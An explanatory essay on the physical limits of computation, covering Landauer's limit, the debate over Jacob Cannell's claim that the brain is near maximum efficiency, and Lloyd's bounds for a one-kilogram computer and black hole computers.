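Landauer's limit is proportional to temperature, so a colder computer could erase more bits per joule, but refrigerating it doesn't reduce the minimum total energy needed. Even a perfect refrigerator that moves heat from a computer at 3 kelvin to a room at 300 kelvin releases 100 times as much heat into the room as it removes from the computer. The minimum total energy per erased bit is therefore 100 times the limit at 3 kelvin, which equals the limit at 300 kelvin. Cooling may still make a particular chip work better, but the limit depends on the temperature of the surroundings where the heat ends up.

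Sandberg and colleagues considered what this would mean for an advanced civilization that wants to compute as much as possible. The coldest surroundings widely available are the background radiation left over from the early universe, now at about 3 kelvin. As the universe expands, its temperature should fall to about 3 × 10^-30 kelvin in 1.4 trillion years. Each joule could then erase about 10^30 times as many bits as now. Sandberg and colleagues suggested that we see no aliens because they have gathered resources and are waiting for the universe to cool.

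Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, accept Landauer's limit but reject this conclusion. They argue that the capacity to absorb entropy is the scarce resource, not energy. Matter has this capacity whenever it is less disordered than it could be, and one bit of it is enough to erase one bit of data at any background temperature.

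For example, an engine that runs on the temperature difference between a hot object and a cold one can power erasures and put the entropy into the cold object until both reach the same temperature. If the objects' entropy starts at S and could rise to S_max, the number of erasures is at most (S_max − S) / (k ln 2). This limit doesn't depend on the temperature of deep space, so waiting for space to cool doesn't allow more erasures. Sandberg and colleagues had implicitly assumed that all the entropy must go into the background radiation.

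Waiting would help only after a civilization had used up all such differences within the matter it could reach. Its only remaining resource would then be the temperature difference between that matter and the colder sky. If the matter was twice as warm as the background, waiting until it was ten times as warm as the background would allow about 22 times as many erasures. Even then, Bennett and colleagues note, the civilization could first enclose some of the background radiation in insulated containers and transfer entropy to it, until it ran out of matter to build more containers.

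## How close the human brain is to its physical limits

At body temperature (about 310 kelvin), Landauer's limit would allow the human brain to erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits per second with its 20 watts. How far the brain falls short of that maximum depends on how much computing it does, which nobody can measure directly.

### Estimates of the brain's computing rate

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared four ways to estimate how fast a computer would have to be to do what the brain does:

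- Count the signals that pass between neurons, and multiply by the number of operations needed to model each one.
- Take a part of the brain whose job computers can already do roughly, such as the retina, and scale up to the whole.
- Use the brain's power and Landauer's limit to find a speed it can't exceed.
- Work from the amount of information that neurons send one another.

Carlsmith gave more weight to the first method than to the second, partly because the retina may be unlike the rest of the brain. Jacob Cannell, who argues that evolution comes close to physical limits, also counts signals. By his figures, the brain has about 2 × 10^14 synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes a signal to another, and each handles a signal about every two seconds on average. That makes 10^14 signals per second. If modeling a signal takes one to ten arithmetic operations, the total is 10^14 to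 10^15 FLOP/s.

Carlsmith's own range is wider, from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. He thinks 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, given the right software. Cotra's report drew on his and used the same figure. He gives less than a 10% chance that matching the brain takes more than 10^21 FLOP/s. At that speed, 20 watts would allow only about seven bit erasures per operation.

At 10^15 operations per second, with one bit erased each time, the brain would be 6.8 orders of magnitude below Landauer's limit. The gap shrinks if each operation has to erase more bits:

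| Bits erased per operation | Gap at 10^13 operations per second | Gap at 10^15 | Gap at 10^17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.8 orders of magnitude | 6.8 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 7.8 | 5.8 | 3.8 |
| 1,000 | 5.8 | 3.8 | 1.8 |
| 100,000 | 3.8 | 1.8 | impossible |

The last combination would take 10^22 erasures per second, more than 20 watts allows.

The comparison with chips is just as uncertain. A brain that does 10^15 operations per second performs 5 × 10^13 per joule, about five times as many as NVIDIA's Rubin chip at its peak. If the brain does 10^13 operations per second, Rubin is about 20 times as efficient.

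### Cannell's case that the brain is near the limit

In an essay on brain efficiency, Cannell argued that Landauer's limit is the wrong standard because no practical computer could come near it. His first reason is that noise causes errors. He assumes that real devices need about 5 to 50 times the minimum energy per bit to keep errors rare, depending on how reliable they have to be.

His second reason is that a synapse does more than switch a bit. It multiplies the incoming signal by the strength of the connection. It does this by letting ions (charged atoms) through a membrane, and the number that get through varies randomly. With N ions, the variation is on the order of √N, so the synapse can distinguish only about √N levels of signal. 8-bit precision means 256 levels, which takes about 65,000 ions. Cannell rounds this up to 10^5, which is also roughly how many ions cross the membrane in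 a typical signal. At about five times Landauer's limit per ion, one multiplication takes around 10^-15 joules, and 10^15 multiplications per second take about 1 watt.

Moving signals takes energy too. Cannell models a wire as a row of tiles, each about a nanometer long, that copy a bit from one to the next. He assumes each copy takes 10^-19 joules. The brain contains roughly a million kilometers of nerve fiber, or 10^18 nanometers, carrying about 10 bits per second. Multiplying the energy per copy by the length in nanometers and the bit rate gives another watt.

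Cannell estimates that the brain's work needs about 2 watts, so a brain that runs on 10 to 20 watts is within about a factor of ten of the best possible efficiency. He restricts the claim to conventional computers, which lose the energy of each signal as heat. He accepts that reversible computing and light-based connections could do better in theory, but considers them too bulky, slow or sensitive to noise to replace ordinary circuits.

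### The prize contest

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel was impressed by the essay and puzzled that so few people had discussed it. In 2023 he offered a prize for checking it in depth. *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* set out the rules, and the contest drew more than a hundred technical comments.

Yudkowsky asked how a brain could possibly be within three orders of magnitude of the thermodynamic limit. About 10,000 molecules cross the gap at a synapse to deliver each signal, the neuron then pumps thousands of ions back out through its membrane, and both steps release heat. Cannell answered that a synapse also stores the strength of its connection and adjusts it as the brain learns. Artificial neural networks seem to need about 8 bits of precision for this, and a device that works by counting noisy particles needs many of them to be that precise. Yudkowsky didn't think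 this explained the 10,000 molecules.

Cannell's answer depends heavily on the 8-bit figure. Each extra bit quadruples the number of particles, so the minimum energy would be 64 times lower at 5 bits, roughly the precision researchers have measured in one brain region. A digital circuit also avoids the need for 65,000 unreliable particles by storing an 8-bit number in eight reliable bits. Cannell replies that a digital multiplier would use about as much energy as the synapse because it needs about 10,000 transistors joined by some 100,000 short stretches of wire, but this holds only if he is right about how much energy wires use.

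### Wires

Steven Byrnes, who trained as a physicist, disagrees with Jacob Cannell in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023). He points out that moving information has no minimum energy. All the data stored on Earth, for example, travel around the Sun every year using almost no energy. He also rejects the idea that a wire acts as a row of copying devices. When a chip raises the voltage at one end of a wire a tenth of a millimeter long, the voltage rises along the whole wire practically at once. No bits need to be erased because the parts of the wire never hold different bits.

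Chips do lose a lot of energy in their wires, but Byrnes attributes this to the voltage they use. A transistor needs about half a volt to switch reliably, and designers use the same voltage for the wires, although about 0.7 millivolts would be enough to carry a bit clearly above the noise. Because the loss grows with the square of the voltage, chips lose something like a million times more energy in wires than necessary. Avoiding this would take billions of microscopic voltage converters, or a new kind of switch that works at about a millivolt. Some of these devices have been demonstrated in laboratories, but Byrnes doesn't expect them in commercial chips soon.

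Cannell's model predicts roughly the energy that wires in real chips use, which he took as strong evidence for the model. But Byrnes gets a similar number from the ordinary formula for charging a wire to half a volt, so the match doesn't favor Cannell's explanation.

Another contestant, who writes as spxtr, gave a counterexample to Cannell's figure for wires, which was at least 10 femtojoules per bit per millimeter. When 1 watt of signal enters 100 meters of a certain coaxial cable, 0.094 watts come out and the rest becomes heat. In theory the cable can carry 160 billion bits per second under these conditions, so it loses about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimeter. Cannell replied that he had meant only wires packed as densely as possible, and that he regretted calling the limit fundamental. The cable is far too thick to use inside a chip.

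### Erasure and cooling

A third contestant, DaemonicSigil, calculated the time and energy needed to erase a bit. In the discussion of *Time and Energy Costs to Erase a Bit*, Cannell objected that the result was an average over many erasures, some of which fail, while a computer needs every bit to end up in the right state. Experiments suggest that reliable erasure can take little more than the minimum energy if it is slow enough, and 9 milliseconds was slow enough for the vibrating lever that Barros and colleagues tested. Neurons also operate over milliseconds, so noise alone doesn't force them to use many times the minimum. However, the measured energy excludes what the laboratory equipment used to control the lever.

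Cannell and his critics also disagreed about heat. Cannell had calculated that without active cooling, the brain's surface would reach about the boiling point of water, and that a brain a tenth as wide with the same power would reach about 1,200 kelvin. Critics replied that his formula describes objects that lose heat only by radiation, whereas blood cools the brain and fans or liquids cool chips. They added that a smaller brain would have shorter wires, which would use less energy. Cannell answered that he had given the temperatures only to show how much cooling a smaller brain would need. He said shorter wires wouldn't reduce the energy synapses use, so the heat per square centimeter would still rise steeply. But he agreed that this part of the essay wasn't central to his argument.

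Better cooling is possible outside a body. One reader calculated that water flowing at 100 meters per second through pipes with a total cross-section of 100 square centimeters, and warming from 0 to 100°C, would carry away 400 megawatts, as much heat as 20 million brains produce.

### The outcome

In *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, Gietelink Oldenziel awarded $150 each to Byrnes, spxtr, DaemonicSigil and Ege Erdil. Cannell contributed some of the money. Erdil had been the first to suggest testing the claim on a cable. The prizes were for new technical arguments, whether or not they were right, so the prizes don't settle the dispute. But Gietelink Oldenziel, who had once given a talk on Cannell's perspective, became much more skeptical of it. He now thinks the tile model is probably invalid, though he still thinks much of what Cannell wrote about the trade-offs in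 designing brains and computers is sensible.

Cannell's practical conclusion about today's kind of chip has held up better than his physics. He expected the graphics chips of 2021 to be within a factor of 10 to 100 of their maximum energy efficiency. Erdil helped Epoch AI make an estimate by a different method, and its roughly 200-fold improvement on the H100 is not far above Cannell's range.

One reader of the award announcement raised the more basic objection that a chip's FLOP/s rating measures how many multiplications it can do for its user, while the signals at synapses can only be used for what the brain already does. Most people need minutes to multiply two ten-digit numbers on paper, so as a calculator the brain manages far less than one operation per second. Counting each synaptic signal as a useful operation also assumes that thinking requires all of them. If a better design could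 do the same thinking with a thousandth as many signals, the brain would be wasteful even if each signal used the least energy possible.

### How much energy goes on communication

Levy and Calvert (2021), in *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*, separated the energy neurons use to combine their inputs from the energy they use to send the results elsewhere. Their result supports Cannell's view that most of the energy goes to moving signals.

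Levy and Calvert also found that a neuron's computation uses about 10^8 times as much energy per bit as physics requires. An earlier draft of their paper shows roughly how such a number is calculated. It estimated that computation in the cortex uses 0.2 watts and that each neuron's information rate is about 7 bits per second. With about 19 billion neurons in the cortex, that is 1.5 × 10^-12 joules per bit, or about 5 × 10^8 times Landauer's limit.

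Yet the same research suggests that evolution has tuned neurons well. In Levy and Calvert's model, a neuron computes the most bits per joule when it receives about 2,000 successful inputs before it fires, which is close to their estimate from data. So neurons may be near the best version of their design and still be eight orders of magnitude from the physical limit.

The imbalance can be even greater in computers. According to *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*, fetching two 32-bit numbers from memory can take 64,000 times as much energy as adding them. A synapse avoids this because it stores the connection's strength where it uses it. Cannell estimates that a chip with separate memory would need 300 kilowatts to read all the connection strengths of a brain-sized network 100 times per second. AI companies reduce this overhead by serving many users at once, so that the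 chip uses each number many times per fetch.

A brain working on a task uses only about 5% more energy than one at rest, according to a review of brain-imaging studies described in Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think?* (2025). That is about 1 of the brain's 20 watts. The other 19 watts keep the cells alive and support activity that continues all the time, and it isn't clear how much of that activity a thinking machine would need.

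### Speed and size

By other measures the brain is far from the physical limits. Neurons fire at most about 1,000 times per second, and those in the cortex typically fire only a few times per second. Chips complete more than a billion cycles in that time. The fastest nerve fibers carry signals at about 100 meters per second, while signals in metal wires travel at roughly half the speed of light, which is more than a million times as fast. A nerve signal takes at least 1.5 milliseconds to cross 15 centimeters, and light takes half a nanosecond.

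Cannell thinks the brain is slow because it has so little energy. In his model, a machine with the brain's structure uses 10 watts when it runs at 1,000 steps per second, and its power use rises in proportion to its speed, to 10 kilowatts at a million steps per second and 10 megawatts at a billion. With only 10 watts, a designer has to choose between a large, slow memory and a small, fast one. Cannell argues that the large, slow memory suits an animal that has to learn from decades of experience.

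Food and anatomy also limit the brain's size. A brain ten times as large would need 200 watts, about twice what an adult's whole body uses at rest, and the birth canal leaves little room for a larger head. Elephants have about three times as many neurons as people, so neurons don't rule out a larger brain. Packing more neurons into the same skull would be harder. Scientific American's *Faster, Smaller, Better* explains that axons, the long fibers that carry a neuron's signals, may already be about as small as they can be.

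### Ten bits per second

Human behavior also carries only about 10 bits of information per second, according to *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024), which reviewed almost a century of measurements. For example, an expert typist presses about ten keys per second, but each letter adds only about 1 bit because English is so predictable.

Other tasks give similar results. In blindfolded speedcubing, competitors study a Rubik's Cube and then solve it without looking. One record holder took about 5.5 seconds to memorize which of 4.3 × 10^19 arrangements the cube was in. That is 65 bits, or about 12 bits per second. A champion memorizing the order of a shuffled deck of cards took in 18 bits per second. Reading and speech are somewhat faster, at roughly 30 to 45 bits per second.

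Each of the 6 million color-sensitive cells in an eye can transmit about 270 bits per second, so the whole eye can transmit 1.6 billion, about 100 million times what a person acts on. A single neuron in the cortex can transmit around 10 bits per second, as much as a person's entire behavior. Zheng and Meister find plausible reasons why the brain needs so many neurons to process sensory input, but not why it needs so many to handle the few bits that remain.

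*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the figure of 10 bits counts only what changes the result of a task, so it doesn't measure how much computing the brain does. Pressing a key harder adds nothing because it doesn't alter the text. A chess player who chooses one of 32 possible moves produces 5 bits, whether the choice takes a second or an hour of hard thought.

If we treated those bits as the brain's whole output, the brain would use 2 joules per bit, almost 21 orders of magnitude more than Landauer's limit. Cannell's count of synaptic work puts the brain within about one order of magnitude of the best practical design. Both figures are correct, but they measure different things, and neither measures how good the brain's thinking is.

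Estimates of how much a person learns vary just as widely. At 10 bits per second, someone would take in about 1.25 gigabytes in 32 years. Cannell counts compressed sensory input at a million bits per second, which gives 100,000 times as much, and he notes that this roughly matches the storage capacity of the brain's synapses. Zheng and Meister doubt that unconscious learning adds much. When researchers raised kittens surrounded by vertical stripes, the animals' visual systems adapted to the narrower range of angles, but even perfect adaptation would have meant learning only about 2 bits.

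### What a machine could do differently

Even if Cannell is right that no conventional computer could do the brain's work on much less than 10 watts, a machine can use more power than that. In the discussion of the prize, Byrnes pointed out that even if an AI used 1,000 times as much power as a brain, its electricity would cost less per hour than the minimum wage. Such an AI would use 20 kilowatts, which costs $2 an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Cannell replied that the world produces less than 5 terawatts of electricity, enough for at most 250 million such machines. That would limit the number of machines but not how capable each one was, and 250 million AIs that never sleep would still be a very large workforce. Energy matters more for robots, which have to carry their own supply.

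Cannell's own figures also leave room for much greater speed. If a brain-like machine running a million times as fast as the human brain used 10 megawatts, a 100-megawatt data center could power ten of them, each doing a year of human thinking in about 32 seconds. Nobody knows how to build or cool such a machine, and existing chips have a different structure. Cannell estimated that just holding a brain-sized network in memory would take about 1,000 graphics chips from 2021. Those chips could run about 1,000 copies of the network at human speed, using about a kilowatt per copy, but they couldn't run one copy 1,000 times as fast.

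Even that would be a large advantage over people, since every copy would start with everything the original had learned. A machine could also use methods that don't suit neurons. People recognize objects in a fraction of a second, which leaves time for only a few dozen steps from one group of neurons to the next. An algorithm that needed far fewer operations in total, but had to do thousands of them one after another, would be too slow for an animal that had to react quickly, while a chip might run it in less than a millisecond.

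### Efficiency and the pace of AI progress

Cannell accepts that machines can use more power than brains, but he thinks efficiency matters mainly for how fast AI would improve after it matched people. If the practical limits allowed chips to be a million times more efficient than brains, chips could keep improving long after they matched brains, and AI that helped design them might make those improvements very quickly. If brains are already close to the limits, chips will have little room left to improve once they are as efficient as brains.

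Cannell therefore expects AI's abilities to improve gradually. Developers would then have many chances to find and correct mistakes in how they train AI, for instance by testing systems in simulated worlds. He also thinks that because evolution optimized the brain's hardware so well, it probably optimized the brain's learning methods too, which would leave less room for improvement through better software.

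Efficient hardware is weak evidence of efficient software, because energy measurements don't show how much a synapse's work contributes to learning. Evolution has also had much less time to work on recent human abilities, such as language, than on the neuron. And the argument about hardware covers only the efficiency of each chip, while companies can also buy more chips. Cannell estimates that the chips NVIDIA made in 2021 could perform as many operations per second as 5 million brains, though limited memory might allow them to run only a few thousand brain-sized networks.

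Cannell also wrote that the main obstacle to human-level AI was not knowing the right algorithms, and that about 1,000 chips could train a brain-sized model in a month if people knew the brain's remaining secrets. If so, discovering those algorithms could cause the kind of jump he doesn't expect, because developers could immediately use them on all the chips they already had.

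## The fastest computer that one kilogram of matter allows

Physics limits how much computing a given amount of matter can do. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), Seth Lloyd calculated this limit for a computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one liter, roughly the size of a laptop. Lloyd is an MIT professor who later co-wrote the count of evolution's chemical operations described earlier. He set aside the question of how to build such a computer, and his calculation needs only a few constants of nature, such as the speed of light and the strength of gravity.

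### Energy and speed

A bit has fully changed only when a measurement can distinguish its new state from its old one with certainty. Physicists call two such quantum states orthogonal. Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution* (1998), proved that the time a system takes to reach an orthogonal state is

t ≥ h / 4E.

This is the Margolus–Levitin bound. Here h is Planck's constant, 6.63 × 10^-34 joule-seconds, and E is the system's average energy above its lowest possible energy.

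A simple case shows why more energy allows faster change. A quantum state with a definite energy oscillates at a frequency equal to that energy divided by h. Suppose a bit is in an equal combination of two such states, one with energy 0 and one with energy 2E, so that its average energy is E. The zero-energy part doesn't change, while the other part completes half a cycle in time h/4E. This reverses the sign of that part, which makes the combination orthogonal to the original.

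No other combination reaches an orthogonal state sooner. If the system has probability pₙ of having energy Eₙ, it does so only when Σ pₙ cos xₙ and Σ pₙ sin xₙ are both zero, where xₙ = 2πEₙt/h. For x ≥ 0, cos x is at least 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x). Averaging this over the energies gives 0 ≥ 1 − 4Et/h, so t is at least h/4E.

Lloyd assumed that every logical operation takes some part of the computer to an orthogonal state. A computer with energy E can then perform at most 4E/h operations per second. By Einstein's formula E = mc², one kilogram contains 9.0 × 10^16 joules, so the limit is

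4 × 9.0 × 10^16 / (6.63 × 10^-34) = 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second.

Dividing the work among more parts doesn't change this total. If a thousand logic gates share the energy equally, each runs at a thousandth of the speed. However, the figure applies to bits that flip back and forth between two states. Margolus and Levitin showed that a system passing through a long sequence of different states takes twice as long per step, which would halve the limit.

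Landauer's limit applies to energy that turns into heat, whereas the Margolus–Levitin bound applies to energy that the computer contains and can in principle keep. The computer could take energy from a battery, use it to operate a gate, and return it to the battery. Each extra joule allows at most 3 × 10^33 more operations per second for as long as it stays in the machine.

Real computers are far slower, mainly because nearly all their energy is in the mass of their atoms, where it isn't used for computing. They also use huge numbers of electrons for each bit. Some experimental quantum computers store a bit in a single atomic nucleus and flip it as fast as the bound allows for the energy involved, but that energy, which comes from a magnetic field acting on the nucleus, is tiny. To use all 9.0 × 10^16 joules, about the energy released by exploding 21 million tons of TNT, a computer would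 have to convert its whole mass into other forms of energy.

### Entropy and memory

A memory of n bits needs 2^n distinguishable states, so a system with W possible states can store log₂ W bits. Its maximum entropy is k ln W, so dividing that by k ln 2 gives its memory in bits.

To estimate the computer's memory, Lloyd imagined turning the kilogram into light inside the one-liter volume. Light in a volume V at temperature T has an energy of aVT⁴, where a is 7.57 × 10^-16 joules per cubic meter per kelvin to the fourth power. Setting this equal to the kilogram's energy, 9.0 × 10^16 joules, gives a temperature of about 5.9 × 10^8 kelvin. The entropy of the light is 4E/(3T), or 2.0 × 10^8 joules per kelvin, which corresponds to 2.1 × 10^31 bits. Other kinds of particles would add a little memory, but even 10,000 times as many kinds would increase it only tenfold.

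If the computer uses all of this memory, each bit flips about 2.5 × 10^19 times per second. Each bit therefore flips about eight billion times in the third of a nanosecond that light takes to cross the ten-centimeter machine. Distant parts would have to work independently for billions of steps, which suits problems that divide into many separate pieces but not calculations in which each step needs the result of the previous one.

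### Why it probably can't run at full speed

Lloyd compares the working computer to a thermonuclear explosion, and nobody knows how to control matter in that state. Even if we could control its design perfectly, the computer would have to correct errors, which means erasing bits. At 5.9 × 10^8 kelvin, erasing a bit takes at least 5.6 × 10^-15 joules (Landauer's limit), about two million times the minimum at room temperature.

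The heat can leave only through the surface. A cube ten centimeters wide at this temperature can radiate away about 7 × 10^40 bits of errors per second. The computer performs 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second, so no more than about one in ten billion can go wrong. At that error rate, it would give off 4 × 10^26 watts, slightly more than the Sun. It would have to take in energy at the same rate, enough to replace its entire mass more than four times per nanosecond.

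Fewer errors would produce less heat, but to reduce the heat to 100 megawatts, the power of a large data center, the computer could make only one error in 3 × 10^28 operations. Lloyd concludes that the machine would have to run below the maximum speed that the laws of physics allow.

### One kilogram of ordinary matter

A computer that left its atoms intact would avoid these temperatures. A kilogram of ordinary matter has about 10^25 atomic nuclei, and Lloyd supposes that each stores one bit. The electric and magnetic forces between nuclei and electrons would allow about 10^15 operations per second on each bit, or about 10^40 per second for the whole kilogram.

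Storage this dense is plausible, because DNA already stores a bit in about 50 atoms. Getting the data in and out would be harder. At 10^12 bits per second, reading all 10^25 bits through one channel would take about 300,000 years, so the machine would need an enormous number of channels working in parallel.

Heat is a more serious obstacle to reaching this speed. If every operation erased one bit at room temperature, 10^40 operations per second would release at least 3 × 10^19 watts. To stay within one kilowatt, the computer could erase only one bit in about 3 × 10^16 operations, including erasures for error correction. The ordinary-matter figure is therefore reachable only if the computing is almost perfectly reversible.

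Such a machine would perform the 10^41 arithmetic operations in Cotra's estimate for rerunning evolution in about three hours, if each one needed a thousand logical operations.

### Compressing the computer into a black hole

Signals take less time to cross a smaller computer. The smallest possible size for a mass m is its Schwarzschild radius, 2Gm/c², where G is the gravitational constant. Anything smaller becomes a black hole. For one kilogram, the radius is 1.5 × 10^-27 meters, about two trillionths of the radius of a proton.

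Compressing the kilogram into a black hole doesn't change the Lloyd limit of 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second, because the energy stays the same, but it makes the memory much smaller. A black hole's entropy is proportional to the area of its horizon, the surface from which nothing can return, and for one kilogram this gives 3.8 × 10^16 bits, or about 4.8 petabytes. Because the energy is divided among so few bits, each one flips every 7 × 10^-35 seconds. A signal takes 1.6 × 10^-35 seconds to travel around the horizon, so any bit can affect any other within a single operation, and the computer works serially.

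Black holes lose mass by emitting Hawking radiation, and small ones do so extremely fast. Lloyd estimates that a one-kilogram black hole computer would evaporate in about 10^-19 seconds, after performing some 10^32 operations. A brain performing 10^15 operations per second would need about three billion years to do as many.

The black hole's lifetime depends on how many kinds of particles it can emit. Lloyd allowed for 10 to 100 kinds, and regarded 10^32 operations as an upper limit because there are probably more kinds. A formula in Reilly and Lloyd (2025), *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers*, gives a lifetime of about 8 × 10^-17 seconds, but it leaves out most of the particles that such a hot black hole would emit.

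### The Bekenstein bound

The black hole's memory is the most that its mass and size allow. Jacob Bekenstein proposed in the early 1980s that a system of radius R and energy E can hold at most

2πRE / (ħc ln 2) bits,

where c is the speed of light and ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. For a kilogram in a one-liter sphere, this Bekenstein bound is 1.6 × 10^42 bits, about 75 billion times what Lloyd's hot light would store. The bound shrinks in proportion to the radius. At the Schwarzschild radius it is 3.8 × 10^16 bits, exactly what the black hole holds.

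Bekenstein arrived at the bound by thinking about what happens when matter falls into a black hole. *Quantum Shannon Theory* (2016) explains that if a region could hold more entropy than this, we could add matter until it collapsed into a black hole with less entropy than the region had before, which would break the second law of thermodynamics. But the bound doesn't depend on gravity, and *Relative Entropy and Holography* (2013) attributes it only to quantum mechanics and special relativity.

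Making the bound precise took decades. In quantum field theory, even an empty region has infinite entropy because of very short-wavelength fluctuations at its boundary. The physicist Horacio Casini solved this by subtracting the entropy of empty space, and the resulting version of the bound follows from a general theorem. Longo (2024), in *A Bekenstein-type bound in QFT*, proved a related limit for any region between two parallel planes. According to *Relative entropy for $\lambda \phi^4$ in the Rindler wedge* (2026), weaker versions also hold when the matter is only approximately confined to the region.

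These results limit entropy, which isn't always the same as usable information. Hayden and Wang (2023), in *What exactly does Bekenstein bound?*, tested the difference with a sender who can use all of space and a receiver who can reach only part of it. The Bekenstein bound limited how many ordinary bits and quantum bits got through, but not how many "zero-bits", a weaker kind of quantum information that the receiver can use to check whether a state matches a given one. When the sender's space and energy were restricted too, the bound also applied to zero-bits. The bound therefore remains a well-supported limit on a computer's ordinary memory.

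### Getting an answer out of a black hole

A black hole can be a useful computer only if its radiation carries the answer out. This requires that quantum gravity preserve information, so that holes formed from different matter produce different radiation. Lloyd noted that work in string theory suggested that it does, but physicists still have no complete theory of quantum gravity. It must also be possible to arrange the matter that forms the hole so that the hole's natural behavior performs the desired calculation.

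*Black holes as tools for quantum computing by advanced extraterrestrial civilizations* (2023) makes the optimistic argument that black holes are the most efficient stores of information and that we might detect radiation from alien computers made of them. But a black hole would be useful as a computer only if someone could read the result.

According to Reilly and Lloyd, the first radiation to emerge from the black hole looks completely random, and an observer can begin to extract the answer only after about half the hole's lifetime, by making suitable measurements on all the radiation emitted so far. These measurements may require full knowledge of how the hole works inside.

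They also found that errors would overwhelm the memory. The number of operations a black hole performs in its lifetime grows with the fourth power of its mass, but its memory grows only with the square. A one-kilogram hole would have to make fewer than about one error in 2 × 10^15 operations, or it would run out of room to store the information about its errors. Black holes also seem to scramble information as thoroughly as a strong cipher, so decoding the radiation could itself take an impossible amount of computing. Reilly and Lloyd find it hard to imagine, even in principle, how anyone could program a black hole and decode the result.

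### Bremermann's limit and serial speed

The idea of a mass-based limit predates the Margolus–Levitin bound. In *From Self-Organizing Systems-1962*, the mathematician Hans Bremermann conjectured that neither machines nor living things can process more than 2 × 10^47 bits per second per gram of their mass, including their power supply. That is 2 × 10^50 per kilogram, a little over a third of Lloyd's figure. Critics objected that Bremermann had misinterpreted the quantum uncertainty relation between energy and time, a problem that Margolus and Levitin's proof avoids.

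Bremermann's limit also does not account for the size of the computer. Gorelik (2009), in *Bremermann's Limit and cGh-physics*, pointed out that each step of a serial computer must last long enough for light to cross it, and that gravity prevents the computer from being smaller than a black hole of the same mass. Together with the quantum limit, these constraints cap any serial computer at about 10^43 steps per second, whatever its mass. A one-kilogram computer would be too large to reach that rate, and the same reasoning limits it to about 4 × 10^35 steps per second.

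Ng, in *Clocks, Computers, Black Holes, Spacetime Foam, and Holographic Principle*, derived a similar speed of 10^35 steps per second for a one-kilogram black hole and concluded that Lloyd's figure of about 10^51 operations per second was wrong. But the two figures may measure different things, since Ng calculated how often the computer can take a step, while Lloyd added up the operations on all its bits. If each of the 10^16 bits flips 10^35 times per second, the total is 10^51 operations per second.

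### Jordan's objection

A more fundamental objection is that energy might not limit computing speed at all. The Margolus–Levitin bound limits how often a system can reach an orthogonal state, and Lloyd's calculation assumes that every operation requires this. In *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, Jordan (2017) designed quantum computers whose operations don't require reaching an orthogonal state.

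In Jordan's design, some quantum bits do the calculation and others act as a clock that tracks which step it has reached. The clock's state is a quantum wave spread over as many steps as the whole program contains, and it moves along the sequence of steps. Because the wave is so wide, moving it forward by one step hardly changes the overall state.

To run a program of G operations, Jordan adds G steps that do nothing before it and another G after it. The wave begins in the first idle stretch and ends in the last one, after every operation has taken place. The computer passes through only about three orthogonal states, however large G is. A real wave would also spread out as it moved, so another version uses longer idle stretches. In that version, the computer gives the finished answer at least 88% of the time.

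This doesn't allow unlimited speed. In the basic design, energy is proportional to 1/G² and speed to 1/G, so a longer program gets more operations per second from each joule but runs more slowly. Jordan's methods could increase the speed without limit only if the forces between the quantum bits also grew without limit. No one knows whether another design could avoid this requirement, or whether such low-energy computers could tolerate noise.

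Jordan expects a speed limit to reappear if we also assume that quantum bits can't be packed too densely and that signals can't travel faster than light. In a liter with 10^25 atoms, neighboring atoms are about 5 × 10^-10 meters apart, and light takes 1.5 × 10^-18 seconds to pass between them. If the atoms work in pairs, they can perform at most about 3 × 10^42 two-bit operations per second, so Lloyd's estimate of 10^40 for ordinary matter is still plausible. His figure of 5.4 × 10^50 is less secure because it limits how many distinct states a kilogram can pass through per second, not necessarily how many useful operations it can perform.

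Others have reached similar conclusions. The review *Quantum speed limits* (2017) describes Jordan's extra assumptions as necessary for a realistic limit. *Computing with a single qubit faster than the computation quantum speed limit* (Sinitsyn, 2017) gives an example in which one quantum bit solves a problem faster than the bound allows for classical hardware, because it uses non-orthogonal states.

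Ordinary machines may face a stricter limit than Lloyd's. *Quantum Frequential Computing* (Woods, 2024) found that, for a fixed running time, a computer's maximum speed grows only with the square root of its power when the system controlling its gates behaves classically. A hundred times the power then allows ten times the speed, whereas with quantum control it would allow nearly a hundred times the speed, even if the bits were classical.

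### Using relativity to save time

Relativity seems to offer another way around the limits. A traveler who leaves Earth, accelerates and returns ages less than the people who stayed behind. A computer left at home could therefore do many years of work while the traveler ages one year. General relativity, taken alone, would allow a computer in some curved spacetimes to perform infinitely many steps in a finite time. Such a computer could solve problems that no ordinary computer can, such as deciding whether any given program will ever stop.

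Borsten and Kim (2026), in *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity*, found that quantum effects prevent infinite computing in the cases they examined. For example, empty space feels hot to an accelerating traveler, so the temperature the traveler can survive limits the acceleration. The time saved can grow exponentially, but it stays finite. This limit is far too high to matter in practice, since even a traveler that can survive only room temperature could accelerate at about 7 × 10^22 meters per second squared.

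### Targets and impossibilities

Lloyd's *Computational capacity of the universe* (2001) applies the energy limit to everything we can in principle have observed. Multiplying the energy of all this matter by the age of the universe, and dividing by ħ, gives about 10^120 operations since the Big Bang. The matter could store about 10^90 bits, or 10^120 if gravity can store information too. By Lloyd's deliberately high estimate, all computers built by 2001 had performed about 10^31 operations.

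| System | Operations per second | Memory (bits) | What the figures are good for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human brain | 10^15 | about 10^15 | Already exists |
| 20 watts at Landauer's limit and body temperature | 7 × 10^21 bit erasures | not limited | Engineering target |
| One kilogram of ordinary matter | 10^40 | 10^25 | Memory is a target; speed needs almost perfect reversibility |
| One kilogram as light in a liter | 5.4 × 10^50 | 2 × 10^31 | Only rules things out |
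| One-kilogram black hole | 5.4 × 10^50 for 10^-19 seconds | 4 × 10^16 | Only rules things out |
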